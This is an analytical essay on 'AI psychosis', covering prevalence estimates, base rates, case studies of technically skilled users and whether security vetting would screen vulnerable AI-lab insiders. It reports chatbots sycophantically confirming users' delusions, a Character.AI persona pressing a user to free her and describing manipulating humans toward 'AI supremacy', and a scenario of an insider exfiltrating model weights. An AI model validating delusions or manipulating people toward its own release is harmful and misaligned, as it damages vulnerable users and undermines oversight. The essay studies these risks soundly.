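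Eleven patients out of 54,000 is about 1 in 4,900, but that can only be a minimum. Chatbots are mentioned in the notes of only 0.23 percent of patients, and far more must have used one. Doctors there do not routinely ask about chatbot use, and Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg." The search also ended in June 2025, as the first wave of publicity was reaching doctors. Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so its evidence that chatbots may be risky applies only to people with mental illness.

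Neither search can show that the chatbot caused the deterioration. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* quotes the researcher Sarma, who calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Someone may talk to a chatbot all night because they are already becoming manic.

### Three attempts at a rate

Three widely quoted estimates try to say how common the problem is. They count different things, and their units differ as well.

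OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 people. *An Echo Chamber of One* cautions that the figure does not separate delusions associated with AI from psychosis in general. For example, a man with long-standing schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT about the voices he hears would count, even if ChatGPT responded appropriately.

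OpenAI's figure counts "possible" signs of psychosis or mania, so it may include users without real signs of either. OpenAI explains in a footnote that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In an invented example, a detector catches 90 percent of users with real signs and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. If 0.022 percent of users had real signs, it would flag 0.07 percent of all users, and fewer than a third of those flagged would have real signs. OpenAI has not published the error rates that outsiders would need to estimate the true share.

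The 0.07 percent figure may also leave out some cases. OpenAI classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal and says it began with psychosis and mania. A user who is calm, sleeps well and firmly believes that a chatbot has helped overturn modern physics might not be counted, although such people feature in many of the published cases.

For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He did not say in advance what the survey was about, to avoid attracting people with a story to tell. The main question was whether the respondent, or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends, had shown signs of "AI psychosis". Of the 4,156 respondents, about 1.7 percent said yes, and they reported 77 cases in all.

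To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers besides the 100 friends. That makes 4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, and 77 cases among them is about 1 in 8,000. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

Respondents may not be able to survey their 150 closest acquaintances from memory, so Alexander also asked them how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael, two traits with known frequencies. The answers implied that 0.3 percent had an identical twin, against a true figure of 0.4 percent, and that 1.2 percent were named Michael, against 1.3 percent in the United States. If respondents had been thinking of only 50 people, the answers would have implied about a third as many Michaels as expected.

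The check supports the estimate of how many people the respondents had in mind, but it can't show that they would notice a delusion. People know which of their friends are called Michael, but a co-worker who thinks that ChatGPT is conscious and has chosen him may tell no one. Alexander accepts this and describes the result as the rate of cases severe enough for friends to notice, which he offers only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

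Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough to classify. Six did not seem psychotic, for instance because they were about romantic attachment. Alexander sorted the other 60 by what the respondent said about the person's history:

| History and outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors such as drug use, an obsession with conspiracy theories or PTSD | 19 |
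| No known risk factors; took up odd ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors; became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group, a tenth of the total, fits the popular idea of a chatbot driving a healthy person mad. Counting only those cases gives Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 people a year.

The strict estimate is too narrow for the question about insiders. It leaves out the 16 people who took up odd ideas but stayed mostly normal. They also had no known risk factors, and they are the most likely to keep their jobs and access. Together the last two groups make up 22 of the 60 cases, or roughly 1 person in 22,000 a year. This figure is uncertain because some of the 22 probably belong higher up the table. Respondents may not have known about a friend's old breakdown, and Alexander recorded risk factors in the second group only if the respondent mentioned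 them.

Among the 20,000 imaginary insiders of the earlier example, Alexander's loose rate gives the same 86 percent chance of at least one case in a year. The chance is about 60 percent at a rate of 1 in 22,000 and 18 percent at the strict rate. So if insiders resemble the people Alexander's readers know, even a fairly low estimate from this survey makes a case among a large group of insiders unsurprising over several years. Those readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than the public, so their co-workers may be a better guide to the staff of AI labs than a national sample would be, though probably not to military officers.

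The third estimate comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude during one week in December 2025. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs. A severe grade on this scale meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

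The model graded 0.076 percent of conversations as severe, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people who are misled seldom come back to report it. They searched both moderate and severe conversations for these signs, so the two rates don't show that most severe conversations did lasting damage.

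Some coverage blurred the difference between potential and confirmed harm. Tangermann, in *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, wrote that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but that figure measures only the risk. Tangermann adds that the study concerned potential rather than confirmed harm and covered only consumer use of Claude.

Many of these distortions are also far less severe than psychosis. They were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, as when Claude declared that a user's partner was clearly a narcissist. In the most extreme cases, Claude agreed with users that they were prophets, or told them that family members and intelligence services were conspiring against them.

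Software development made up about 40 percent of the conversations, and fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe potential to mislead users or to take over their judgments and decisions. The rate was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The study classified conversations by topic, not by user, so the low rate for software doesn't show that engineers are at low risk, because an engineer who uses a chatbot to debug code may also ask it about a failing marriage.

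Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per person requires knowing how the severe conversations are distributed among users. Ten thousand conversations would include seven or eight severe ones on average, which might each come from a different person or all come from one person in a delusional spiral.

### How much psychosis there would be anyway

To judge any of these figures, we need to know how common psychosis would be without chatbots. Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the number of new cases in a period, from prevalence, the number of people who have the condition at a given time. A large meta-analysis in one of the Lancet journals put the incidence of psychotic disorders at 26.6 per 100,000 people a year (95 percent confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7), or about 1 person in 3,800. Another medical reference gives a rate of around 50 per 100,000 for first episodes. Prevalence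 is much higher, at about 1 in 250, because the illness often lasts for years.

In online arguments about "AI psychosis", some people have overstated the rate of first psychotic episodes by a factor of roughly ten to twenty, claiming that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 400 people have one each year. At that rate, 10 to 18 percent of people would have a first episode over forty years of adult life, but only about 1.5 to 3.5 percent ever meet the criteria for a psychotic disorder. The claim probably confuses incidence with prevalence. The mistake favors the skeptics, since a higher background rate makes it easier to explain the reported cases as coincidence.

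Even the correct rate implies many coincidental cases among ChatGPT users. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a figure of 122 million daily users in 2025. At 26.6 per 100,000, about 32,000 of them would have a first episode of psychosis in a year, or 2,700 a month, even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would fall ill within weeks of starting to use it. The overlap may be larger among young people. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data showing that 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice, and first episodes peak at those ages.

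The following table sets the estimates beside the background rates.

| Source | What it counts | Rate | About 1 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a given week | 1,400 users |
| Alexander, loose | People whose friends noticed "AI psychosis" | 12 per 100,000 people a year | 8,000 people |
| Alexander, strict | The same, with no known risk factors and full psychosis | 1 per 100,000 people a year | 100,000 people |
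| Sharma and colleagues, potential | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% of conversations | 1,300 conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues, actual | Conversations with signs that a distortion took hold | 0.048% of conversations | 2,100 conversations |
| Background incidence | New psychotic disorders | 26.6 per 100,000 people a year | 3,800 people |
| Background prevalence | People with ongoing psychosis | 0.4% at any one time | 250 people |

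OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07 percent can't be compared with the incidence of psychosis, which is 26.6 per 100,000 a year, or about 0.0005 percent a week, because OpenAI did not count new cases. Its figure is some 137 times the incidence, but someone with a chronic illness can show signs every week and be counted every week. If the same 560,000 people showed signs all year, the yearly total would be 560,000, and if they were different people each week, it would be 29 million. OpenAI has not said which is closer to the truth.

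Prevalence is a better comparison. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were a random sample of humanity, about 3.2 million of them would have an ongoing psychotic illness, and others would be manic without being psychotic. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is less than a fifth of the psychotic group alone. People who would have been ill anyway could therefore account for the whole figure if about one in six of them showed signs of illness in a typical week.

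The 0.07 percent could still include more cases than existing illness explains. If only one in twenty users who were already ill would normally show signs of it, existing illness would account for 160,000 users and leave 400,000 unexplained. Nobody has measured that fraction, so the 0.07 percent is compatible with chatbots causing a great deal of psychosis or none.

Alexander's strict rate of one extra case per 100,000 people would be just as hard to detect, because it would raise the incidence of psychosis by about 4 percent, which is well within the uncertainty of the background estimate. An increase that small would not produce the visible wave of patients that Torous expected. The absence of such a wave is therefore good evidence against a large increase in severe illness, such as a doubling, but not against a small one.

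### The skeptical argument from numbers

Andy Masley made the best-known version of the case for coincidence in June 2025, in response to an article headlined "Tens of Thousands of AI Users Now Believe ChatGPT Is God". Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, argues as follows:

1. About 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the first group have religious delusions, and about a fifth of the second group do when manic.
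2. So up to 18 million people, or 1 in 444, are especially prone to religious delusions.
3. A billion people use chatbots every week, so about 2.25 million of them are prone to religious delusions.
4. If 10,000 users believe that a chatbot is God, that is 1 user in 100,000, and a tiny fraction of those who were prone to such a belief already.

Masley concludes that we should expect such stories about any product with a billion users. Thousands of people presumably believe that God speaks to them through YouTube's recommendations, but nobody blames YouTube. Masley suggests that the reports surged in April and May 2025 because ChatGPT's user base had doubled at around that time.

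The argument is a useful corrective to headlines that give a count without a denominator, and Masley is open about how rough the numbers are. The 10,000 is an assumption based on press reports. But even with perfect numbers, the argument would show only that there are enough vulnerable users to account for the cases. If 5,000 of the 2.25 million would have developed such a delusion about something else without chatbots, and chatbots raised this to 10,000, then chatbots would have doubled the risk without changing any figure in Masley's calculation. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

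The comparison with YouTube is also questionable. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* relays a suggestion that people in a mental health crisis who once fixated on religious texts now fixate on chatbots. One reader replied that "Bibles don't talk back." The chat logs described earlier support this objection, since the chatbots' messages helped predict what users wrote next. The logs also fit poorly with Masley's claim that ChatGPT says crazy things only to users who push it hard to do so.

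In most of the Human Line Project's reports, the harm began between April and September 2025. ChatGPT gained users in those months, but in April OpenAI also released the unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o and let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations. Weekly users later rose to 900 million. If user numbers alone explained the cases, reported onsets should have kept rising too. They did not, but this is only slight evidence against Masley's explanation, because the project's form closed in February 2026 and families may take months to report a case.

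*Folie à Machine*, an essay by a LessWrong writer called DaystarEld, makes a more basic objection to arguments from the psychosis rate. Another writer had proposed tracking emergency room visits related to schizophrenia, and DaystarEld answers that most of those affected would never go to an emergency room because they do not hallucinate or endanger anyone. They go to work and talk normally, but can no longer revise one set of beliefs when the evidence goes against them. In the comments, a psychiatry resident who had written skeptically about the subject agreed that the usual examples were not people one would expect to see in a clinic. The resident now took the matter more seriously, but still did not consider it a big problem.

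The resident also described many of these beliefs as "overvalued ideas," the psychiatric term for beliefs that a person holds far more strongly than the evidence warrants, while still admitting, when challenged, that the other side has a point. No one knows how many chatbot users have overvalued ideas, but the number could be large. In a Dutch survey of 7,076 people, 1.5 percent met the criteria for a psychotic disorder, but 17.5 percent had at least one psychotic or psychosis-like symptom. If chatbots mostly affect that larger group, many people's judgment could get worse without a rise in the incidence of psychosis. This possibility weakens the argument that users are safe because hospitals haven't seen a surge in cases. It is also hard to test, because the official figures would show no change even if it were true.

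### Do people at risk use chatbots differently?

Masley's calculation assumes that people prone to delusions use chatbots about as much as everyone else. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) tested a similar assumption with a July 2025 online survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. They measured psychosis risk with a 21-item questionnaire about early symptoms and the distress these cause. Of the 846 participants who had used generative AI, 241 scored above the cutoff for elevated risk.

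People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried AI, but more of them used chatbots several times a day (22 percent, compared with 9.9 percent of the low-risk group). They were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46.5 percent against 22.0) or a friend (50.6 against 28.9). Typical session length did not differ significantly between the groups.

In the survey, 47 percent of those who used chatbots several times a day were at elevated risk, compared with 26 percent of the rest. This complicates any comparison between heavy users and the general population. Heavy users would therefore have more psychosis than light users even if chatbots were harmless. We would see the same pattern if heavy use brought on symptoms, and we cannot distinguish these explanations with a survey taken at one moment.

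Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated-risk group, 17.0 percent agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3.1 percent of the low-risk group. For the statement that AI can reveal that "I am a special, unique, or powerful person", the figures were 28.2 and 8.8 percent. Not every item is a sign of delusion, since many sane people would agree with the statement that AI companies use people's data to influence world events. Some participants may also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise their scores on both questionnaires and exaggerate the link between them.

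But the low-risk group was two and a half times as large, so its smaller percentages still represent many people. Of the 121 participants who agreed that AI can reveal how special they are, 53 scored as low risk. An employer who used this questionnaire to turn away everyone at elevated risk would have rejected more than a quarter of these young AI users and still hired 44 percent of those who agreed with that statement.

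## Technically skilled people among the reported cases

Anthony Tan is a technology founder with a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions. In December 2024, after months of talking with ChatGPT, he entered a psychiatric hospital with delusions. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, Tan admits that he should have known more about the dangers than the average person. One reader found the story hard to believe, arguing that anyone with "even a cursory knowledge" of how language models work should be immune.

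Tan is one of several people with technical backgrounds among the reported cases. These cases count against that reader's view, which would give us little reason to worry about engineers at AI labs. The evidence for these cases ranges from a hospital record to a few public posts.

### Five cases

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe the best-documented case in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). The patient, whom they call Ms. A, was a 26-year-old medical professional. She had worked extensively with language models and reported a firm understanding of them, though she had never used a chatbot. She took medication for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, including a stimulant, and had no history of mania or psychosis.

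Ms. A. started using GPT-4o while on call and 36 hours short of sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot for information about him. It warned her that it could not replace him. But it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

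Ms. A's doctors had her chat logs, so they could follow the belief as it formed. In *Diagnostic dilemma*, Pierre told Live Science that the idea came up only that night: "There was no precursor." Still, she brought the question to the chatbot herself. The conversation seems to have turned a grieving person's hope into a conviction, much as Girgis would expect.

Three months later Ms. A fell ill again after stopping the antipsychotic, resuming the stimulant and losing sleep while traveling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that these delusions arose largely without its encouragement. So she could become psychotic without much influence from a chatbot, at least after a first episode. Live Science also asked an outside expert, the neuropsychiatrist Amandeep Jutla of Columbia, who thought the chatbot may have contributed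 to the first episode but was unlikely to be its only cause.

Tan's own case began in September 2024, when he started discussing philosophy with ChatGPT. He had followed AI safety since college, and the conversations grew into a project to solve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to follow human values. ChatGPT praised every connection he made. He spent one or two hours a day on it but told his friends little, because he wanted to perfect the project first. By December he believed that everything was conscious, and that intelligence agencies and a superintelligent AI were watching him. Friends persuaded him to go to the hospital. He recovered with sleep and medication, finished his exams, and now runs a project on the psychological harms of chatbots.

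Tan acknowledges other possible causes. He had been through a similar but milder breakdown before. He was also facing exams, had not slept for a few days, and had taken a cannabis edible to help him sleep. He still gives ChatGPT a central role because the themes of his delusions came straight from his conversations with it. This explains the content of his delusions better than it explains why he became ill, since people who become psychotic often have delusions about whatever was already on their minds.

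Daniel, who gave Futurism only his first name, was a software architect in a leadership role at a large financial company and had worked on machine-learning projects. In January 2024 he bought smart glasses that let him talk to the chatbot Meta AI wherever he was. He was working remotely, his children had left home, and his wife was abroad. Soon he was talking to the chatbot for hours a day, and after the couple moved to the Utah desert to run a resort, he slept much less. He came to believe his mission was to bring about a new dawn for humanity, and he drove into the desert to wait for aliens. When he wondered whether he was going mad, the chatbot replied that a divine revelation and a psychotic episode can be hard to tell apart.

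The delusions faded after about six months, but by then Daniel had lost his job, was deep in debt and barely spoke to his children. He and several relatives told Futurism that he had no history of mania or psychosis. He had struggled with alcoholism but stopped drinking about a year before he bought the glasses. Futurism also had transcripts of his conversations, so its account doesn't depend only on memory. The problem was not confined to OpenAI's products, since Daniel was talking to Meta AI and began before GPT-4o came out.

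The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, retelling an article in The Guardian, described the case of Dennis Biesma, an IT consultant in Amsterdam with 20 years in the field. He tried ChatGPT in late 2024 when a contract ended early, and asked it to speak as the heroine of a book he had written, whom they named Eva. Within weeks the chatbot told him that his attention was making it conscious. He stopped taking consulting work and hired two developers at 120 euros an hour each to build an app that would let other people talk to Eva. Within months he had spent 100,000 euros, been hospitalized three times and attempted suicide.

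Biesma says he had never had a mental illness. He smoked a little cannabis some evenings, as he had for years, and working from home had left him somewhat isolated. Antena 3 reports that more than 60 percent of the Human Line Project's members had no history of mental illness. But more than half of the first-hand reports to the same organization mention an earlier diagnosis, so relying on such statements without medical records would be unwise.

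The fifth case, that of venture capitalist Geoff Lewis, has the least evidence. Wilkins reports in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis* that Lewis posted a video in July 2025 about a "non-governmental system" that he said had harmed more than 7,000 people and ended 12 lives. He also posted long ChatGPT replies that resembled the fiction of the SCP Foundation, a website of horror stories written as secret files. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested that Lewis had accidentally used phrases that triggered this style, because ChatGPT's training data contained so much of the fiction, and that the replies then drew him further in.

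All the claims about Lewis's health come from peers and the press. One AI entrepreneur called the episode the first case of AI-induced psychosis in a "well-respected and high achieving individual", while the podcast host Jason Calacanis could not tell whether it was performance art. Lewis did not answer Wilkins's request for comment, and no diagnosis is public. Lewis said the system had targeted him for eight years, which would mean it started long before ChatGPT existed, and that the chatbot "recognized" a pattern he had already mapped. If this is accurate, ChatGPT at most strengthened a belief he already held. His case may also be weak evidence about people with technical knowledge, because investing in OpenAI does not require knowing how a language model works.

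### How much these people knew

The other four had different kinds of knowledge. Ms. A understood language models but was new to chatbots. Daniel had worked on machine learning, though it is unclear how closely that work related to chatbots. Biesma knew about computers in general. Tan knew why people get attached to AI companions and had heard of a teenager who died by suicide after long use of a companion chatbot. He saw no connection with his own conversations because they were intellectual rather than emotional.

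None of the published accounts describes someone whose job was to train chatbots or test them for sycophancy. Such a person might recognize the pattern sooner. The cases show that a general understanding of language models does not make people immune, but they leave open whether more specific experience would.

Three of the accounts, those of Ms. A, Tan and Daniel, include sleep loss. Biesma also used to lie on the sofa talking to Eva after his wife had gone to bed. Knowing how a language model works is presumably less useful to someone who has hardly slept for days than to the same person when rested.

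### Two earlier cases that are not plainly delusions

Conversations with language models had swayed people in AI before ChatGPT became popular. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked on AI ethics, concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Google fired him after he raised the alarm and published some of his conversations with it.

Many experts thought Lemoine was wrong, but that doesn't make his belief a delusion. There is no agreed test for sentience, and philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could have it. Lemoine took a side in an open dispute and published the conversations that had persuaded him, so other people could judge them. We also can't tell from his position alone whether he held it with the complete conviction that Girgis's definition requires.

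Whether Lemoine's belief counts as a delusion hardly matters for the question about insiders. He worked at a leading AI company, formed the belief partly through conversations with its model, and lost his job for acting on it. He may be the clearest public example of an insider swayed by a chatbot, and he was neither plainly deluded nor the target of deliberate persuasion.

The second early case is a confession posted on the forum LessWrong. The host of *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the post, first read it in January 2023, before GPT-4 was released. The writer was a self-taught software engineer who ran a small startup, had studied AI safety for several years and considered advanced AI the greatest threat to humanity. When Lemoine's story broke, the engineer assumed that someone who really understood the technology would never have such silly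 ideas.

The engineer then spent several days talking to a character called Charlotte on Character.AI, a service that lets users create chatbot characters. A single line of instructions had created Charlotte. The conversations went roughly as follows:

1. The engineer expected crude flirtation and got witty, philosophical conversation instead. An attachment formed.
2. The engineer knew that Charlotte was a program, and found a way around this. If a human personality is only a story that brain cells tell, then a character running on a language model might be just as real.
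3. Charlotte asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for a user's entertainment, and returned to the question whenever the engineer tried to change the subject.
4. The engineer had no access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and told her so. But the engineer began planning to study language models and rebuild Charlotte on a system with better memory, trained on their conversations.
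5. In a new session with the same instructions, Charlotte described manipulating humans to bring about "a new world order of AI supremacy." The shock ended the infatuation.

In the second step, technical knowledge did not prevent the attachment and even helped to justify it. The engineer could generate several different replies to the same message, but kept the impression of a single person by reasoning that a human would also have answered differently in slightly different circumstances.

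This too falls short of a delusion, and is perhaps better called infatuation. The engineer knew throughout that Charlotte was software, and changed course within days when the conversation turned ugly. A reader described the episode as willful self-deception for the sake of a certain kind of experience, and the engineer agreed.

The engineer thought that if Charlotte had been a truly powerful AI, they might have been unable to resist letting her out. That is a guess about an imaginary situation, and the engineer may have been dramatizing. The story is still uncomfortable for an AI lab, because the engineer's lack of access to the weights ruled out one way of letting her out, and some lab employees do have that access.

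### Lab staff and officials in 2026

The cases documented in 2026 do not seem to include a serving official or anyone who was working at an AI lab when their problems began. The closest case is that of David Budden, formerly of Google DeepMind, but it is doubtful whether it belongs here.

Around the start of 2026, Budden was claiming to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. He had bet money on it, and Moškisvet's *AI lahko zavede tudi najpametnejše*, an article on a Slovenian lifestyle site, gives the total as 45,000 dollars. Some people online evidently suspected "AI psychosis", since he posted that he was not suffering from psychosis.

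Users of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, were unimpressed by the claim when they discussed it in *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*, a thread opened by Freeman (2026). Budden's first files did not run, and the only one that passed the checker was far from a complete proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard thought that the connection with DeepMind had given the claim some extra credibility at first, but that this had collapsed within hours. Another participant reported a common belief that Budden was seeking attention for a new startup.

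If that was the motive, Budden may not have believed the claim. He may just as well have been overconfident, or have expected to fill the gaps in time. None of these explanations involves a delusion, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

The ambition was not absurd either. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A few years ago, a person who said that a chatbot had helped them solve one of the great problems of mathematics was almost certainly mistaken, but now someone has to check the proof. This makes it harder for colleagues to spot a grandiose delusion about mathematics or science, especially inside a lab where such results are real.

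Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, said in October 2026 that he had experienced "AI or SI psychosis" about six times in the past year, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says He Has Had 'Cyber Psychosis' Half a Dozen Times* (2026). "SI" presumably stands for superintelligence. He linked the phrase to his belief that AI can understand beauty and good taste. Musk was describing himself in his own words, which don't imply a diagnosis. His use of the phrase mostly shows why a rumor that an executive has "AI psychosis" could mean almost anything.

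### A rumor about a senior person

Abram Demski has passed on a rumor that a high-ranking person somewhere developed "AI psychosis", that those around them did nothing for fear of a scandal, and that the person still held an important position. Demski gives no name, employer or source and acknowledges that the story may be untrue. The rumor is unverified and should not count as a case.

Demski argues that the story is worrying even if false, because someone at a leading AI lab could fall for an AI character or become deluded about it. If that person had access to the model, they could do damage, for instance by copying it out of the lab to protect it. Demski also thinks GPT-4o had already changed the priorities of ordinary, capable people. When OpenAI withdrew the model, its devotees campaigned until the company brought it back.

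Some readers objected to drawing a lesson from a story that might be false. Another replied that a rumor about a neighbor sneaking into your house through a door with a broken lock may remind you to fix the lock, even if the rumor is false. The analogy seems right, but it supports only the claim that labs should consider the possibility, and it gives no information about how often such things happen.

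In the main skeptical reply, which was about base rates, the commenter pointed out that people also became psychotic before chatbots existed, and that those who do so now will naturally leave strange chat logs behind. The commenter used the inflated rate of first episodes described earlier, at which an organization with 5,000 employees would have roughly 12 to 25 a year, rather than the one or two it would have at the measured rate.

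The objection still holds after the correction, but it is weaker. Governments, AI companies and other large institutions have many thousands of senior people, so we should expect a few to have a first psychotic episode in any given year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Many of them presumably use chatbots, so the rumor could be true even if the chatbot had nothing to do with the illness.

One reader answered that the cause didn't matter, because a person with false beliefs about AI was still making important decisions at an AI company. (Demski had not said that the person worked at one.) The skeptic agreed that this would be a problem, but replied that most of the post was about how vulnerable ordinary people are to chatbots. I think both were right. An employer has to deal with a deluded executive whatever caused the delusion, but we need to know the cause to tell whether the case is evidence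 that chatbots can sway insiders.

Another respondent objected to the word "brainwashing" because it suggests an outside force that can make anyone believe anything, and traced the idea to a moral panic about cults and communist prison camps. Cults kept only a few percent of the people they recruited, and they won converts by offering something those people wanted. The respondent compared a chatbot user to someone who has been single for a long time, becomes infatuated, and gives up everything to move to another city. That person is pursuing something that was missing from their life and has not been brainwashed by the other person.

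Several of the cases fit the idea that the danger depends on an unmet need. Ms. A wanted her brother back, and Biesma was at home with free time. If chatbots weakened everyone's judgment at a steady rate, a lab could protect its staff by limiting their hours of use. But if the danger depends on an unmet need, the same number of hours could be harmless for one employee and ruinous for another, and an employee who had been safe could become vulnerable after a death in the family.

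Another commenter thought the reply went too far, because social conditioning plainly works. In some societies, 98 percent of people share one religion. American soldiers who had been "brainwashed" by their captors gave up their new beliefs after returning home, but perhaps only because everyone around them there believed something else. If so, people's beliefs depend on who they talk to every day, and a chatbot could become a large part of that daily conversation. Tan's nightly conversations were somewhat like this, although he soon returned to ordinary life once he was well.

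Readers also questioned Demski's point about GPT-4o. One wanted a clear distinction between a model that plans to keep itself running and a sycophantic model whose fans protest when it disappears, and thought GPT-4o was the second kind. Demski mostly agreed, but maintained that the episode showed what a model could do to people, which a more calculating system could exploit. Another reader thought many of the protesters might simply have lost something they valued. Without knowing how many of them were deluded, we cannot use the protests to measure GPT-4o's ability to delude people.

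### From a handful of cases to a rate

One good counterexample would refute the claim that technical knowledge makes people immune, and Ms. A's case comes close to being one. But technical knowledge could still be a very strong protection despite cases like hers. Suppose there are 20 million software professionals in the world and, without any protection, they would develop noticeable "AI psychosis" at Alexander's loose rate of 1 in 8,000 a year. That would be 2,500 cases a year. If their knowledge prevented 95 percent of them, there would still be 125, more than enough for newspapers to find engineers to write about.

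It would be more informative to compare the share of technically skilled people among the cases with their share among heavy chatbot users. Nobody has good figures for either, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose skilled workers make up 20 percent of reported cases and 10 percent of heavy users. Their odds of becoming a reported case, relative to those of other heavy users, are

(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25.

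This ratio would mean that technical skill more than doubles the risk if skilled people's cases were no more likely to become known than others'. But they may be more likely to, because an engineer who loses touch with reality makes a better story than most, and people such as Tan can write well about their experience and already have an audience. If a skilled person's case is three times as likely to be reported, dividing the ratio by three gives 0.75, which would put skilled workers at lower risk than other heavy users.

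The table shows the same calculation for a million heavy users and 100 reported cases.

| | Skilled workers | Other heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heavy users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Reported cases | 20 | 80 |
| Reported cases per 100,000 users | 20 | 8.9 |
| Chance that a case is reported | 1 in 10 | 1 in 30 |
| Actual cases | 200 | 2,400 |
| Actual cases per 100,000 users | 200 | 267 |

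With these shares, skill appears to raise the risk if skilled people's cases are less than 2.25 times as likely to be reported as other people's, and to lower it if they are more than 2.25 times as likely. Cases among skilled people in senior jobs could also be less likely to be reported, because these people have careers and reputations to protect and their employers may prefer to keep quiet, as in the rumor that Demski heard. If their cases were half as likely to be reported as other people's, the ratio would rise from 2.25 to 4.5.

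The choice of comparison group matters almost as much. Many programmers use chatbots all day, but mostly to write code, and Sharma and colleagues found that coding conversations are far less likely to distort a user's beliefs than conversations about relationships. Suppose skilled workers are 10 percent of heavy users but only 5 percent of the people who have long personal or philosophical conversations with chatbots. The ratio relative to that second group is 4.75 before correcting for reporting and about 1.6 after dividing by three. The same 100 reported cases could therefore suggest that skill protects people or endangers them, depending on two quantities that nobody has measured.

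## What vetting and hiring filter out

The skeptics' argument that governments and employers screen out vulnerable people holds only if the vulnerability has left signs that an investigator or interviewer can find. The US security clearance process is the best-documented example of such screening.

### What a clearance investigation asks

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the steps. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire. An investigator checks the answers against records and may interview the applicant and people who know them. An official called an adjudicator then decides.

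For years the questionnaire has been Standard Form 86. *SF-86 Section 21*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, goes through its main questions on mental health:

- Has a court or government agency ever declared the applicant mentally incompetent?
- Has one ever ordered the applicant to see a mental health professional?
- Has the applicant ever been in hospital for a mental health condition?
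- Has a professional ever diagnosed schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder, another psychotic disorder, delusional disorder, bipolar disorder, or a borderline or antisocial personality disorder?

According to the Psychological Health Center of Excellence (2020), applicants must also disclose any condition they believe substantially harms their judgment or reliability. People in the middle of a delusion are poor judges of this.

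Most of the technically skilled people described earlier could probably have answered no to all four questions before their crises. Ms. A had depression, anxiety and an attention disorder, none of which is on the list. Daniel and Biesma reported no history of psychosis. Tan's earlier, milder breakdown would have counted only if it had led to a diagnosis, a hospital stay or a court order. Other parts of the process might have caught some of them. Investigators ask about alcohol, and US law forbids agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, so Biesma's evening cannabis use would have been a bigger obstacle than anything in his psychiatric history.

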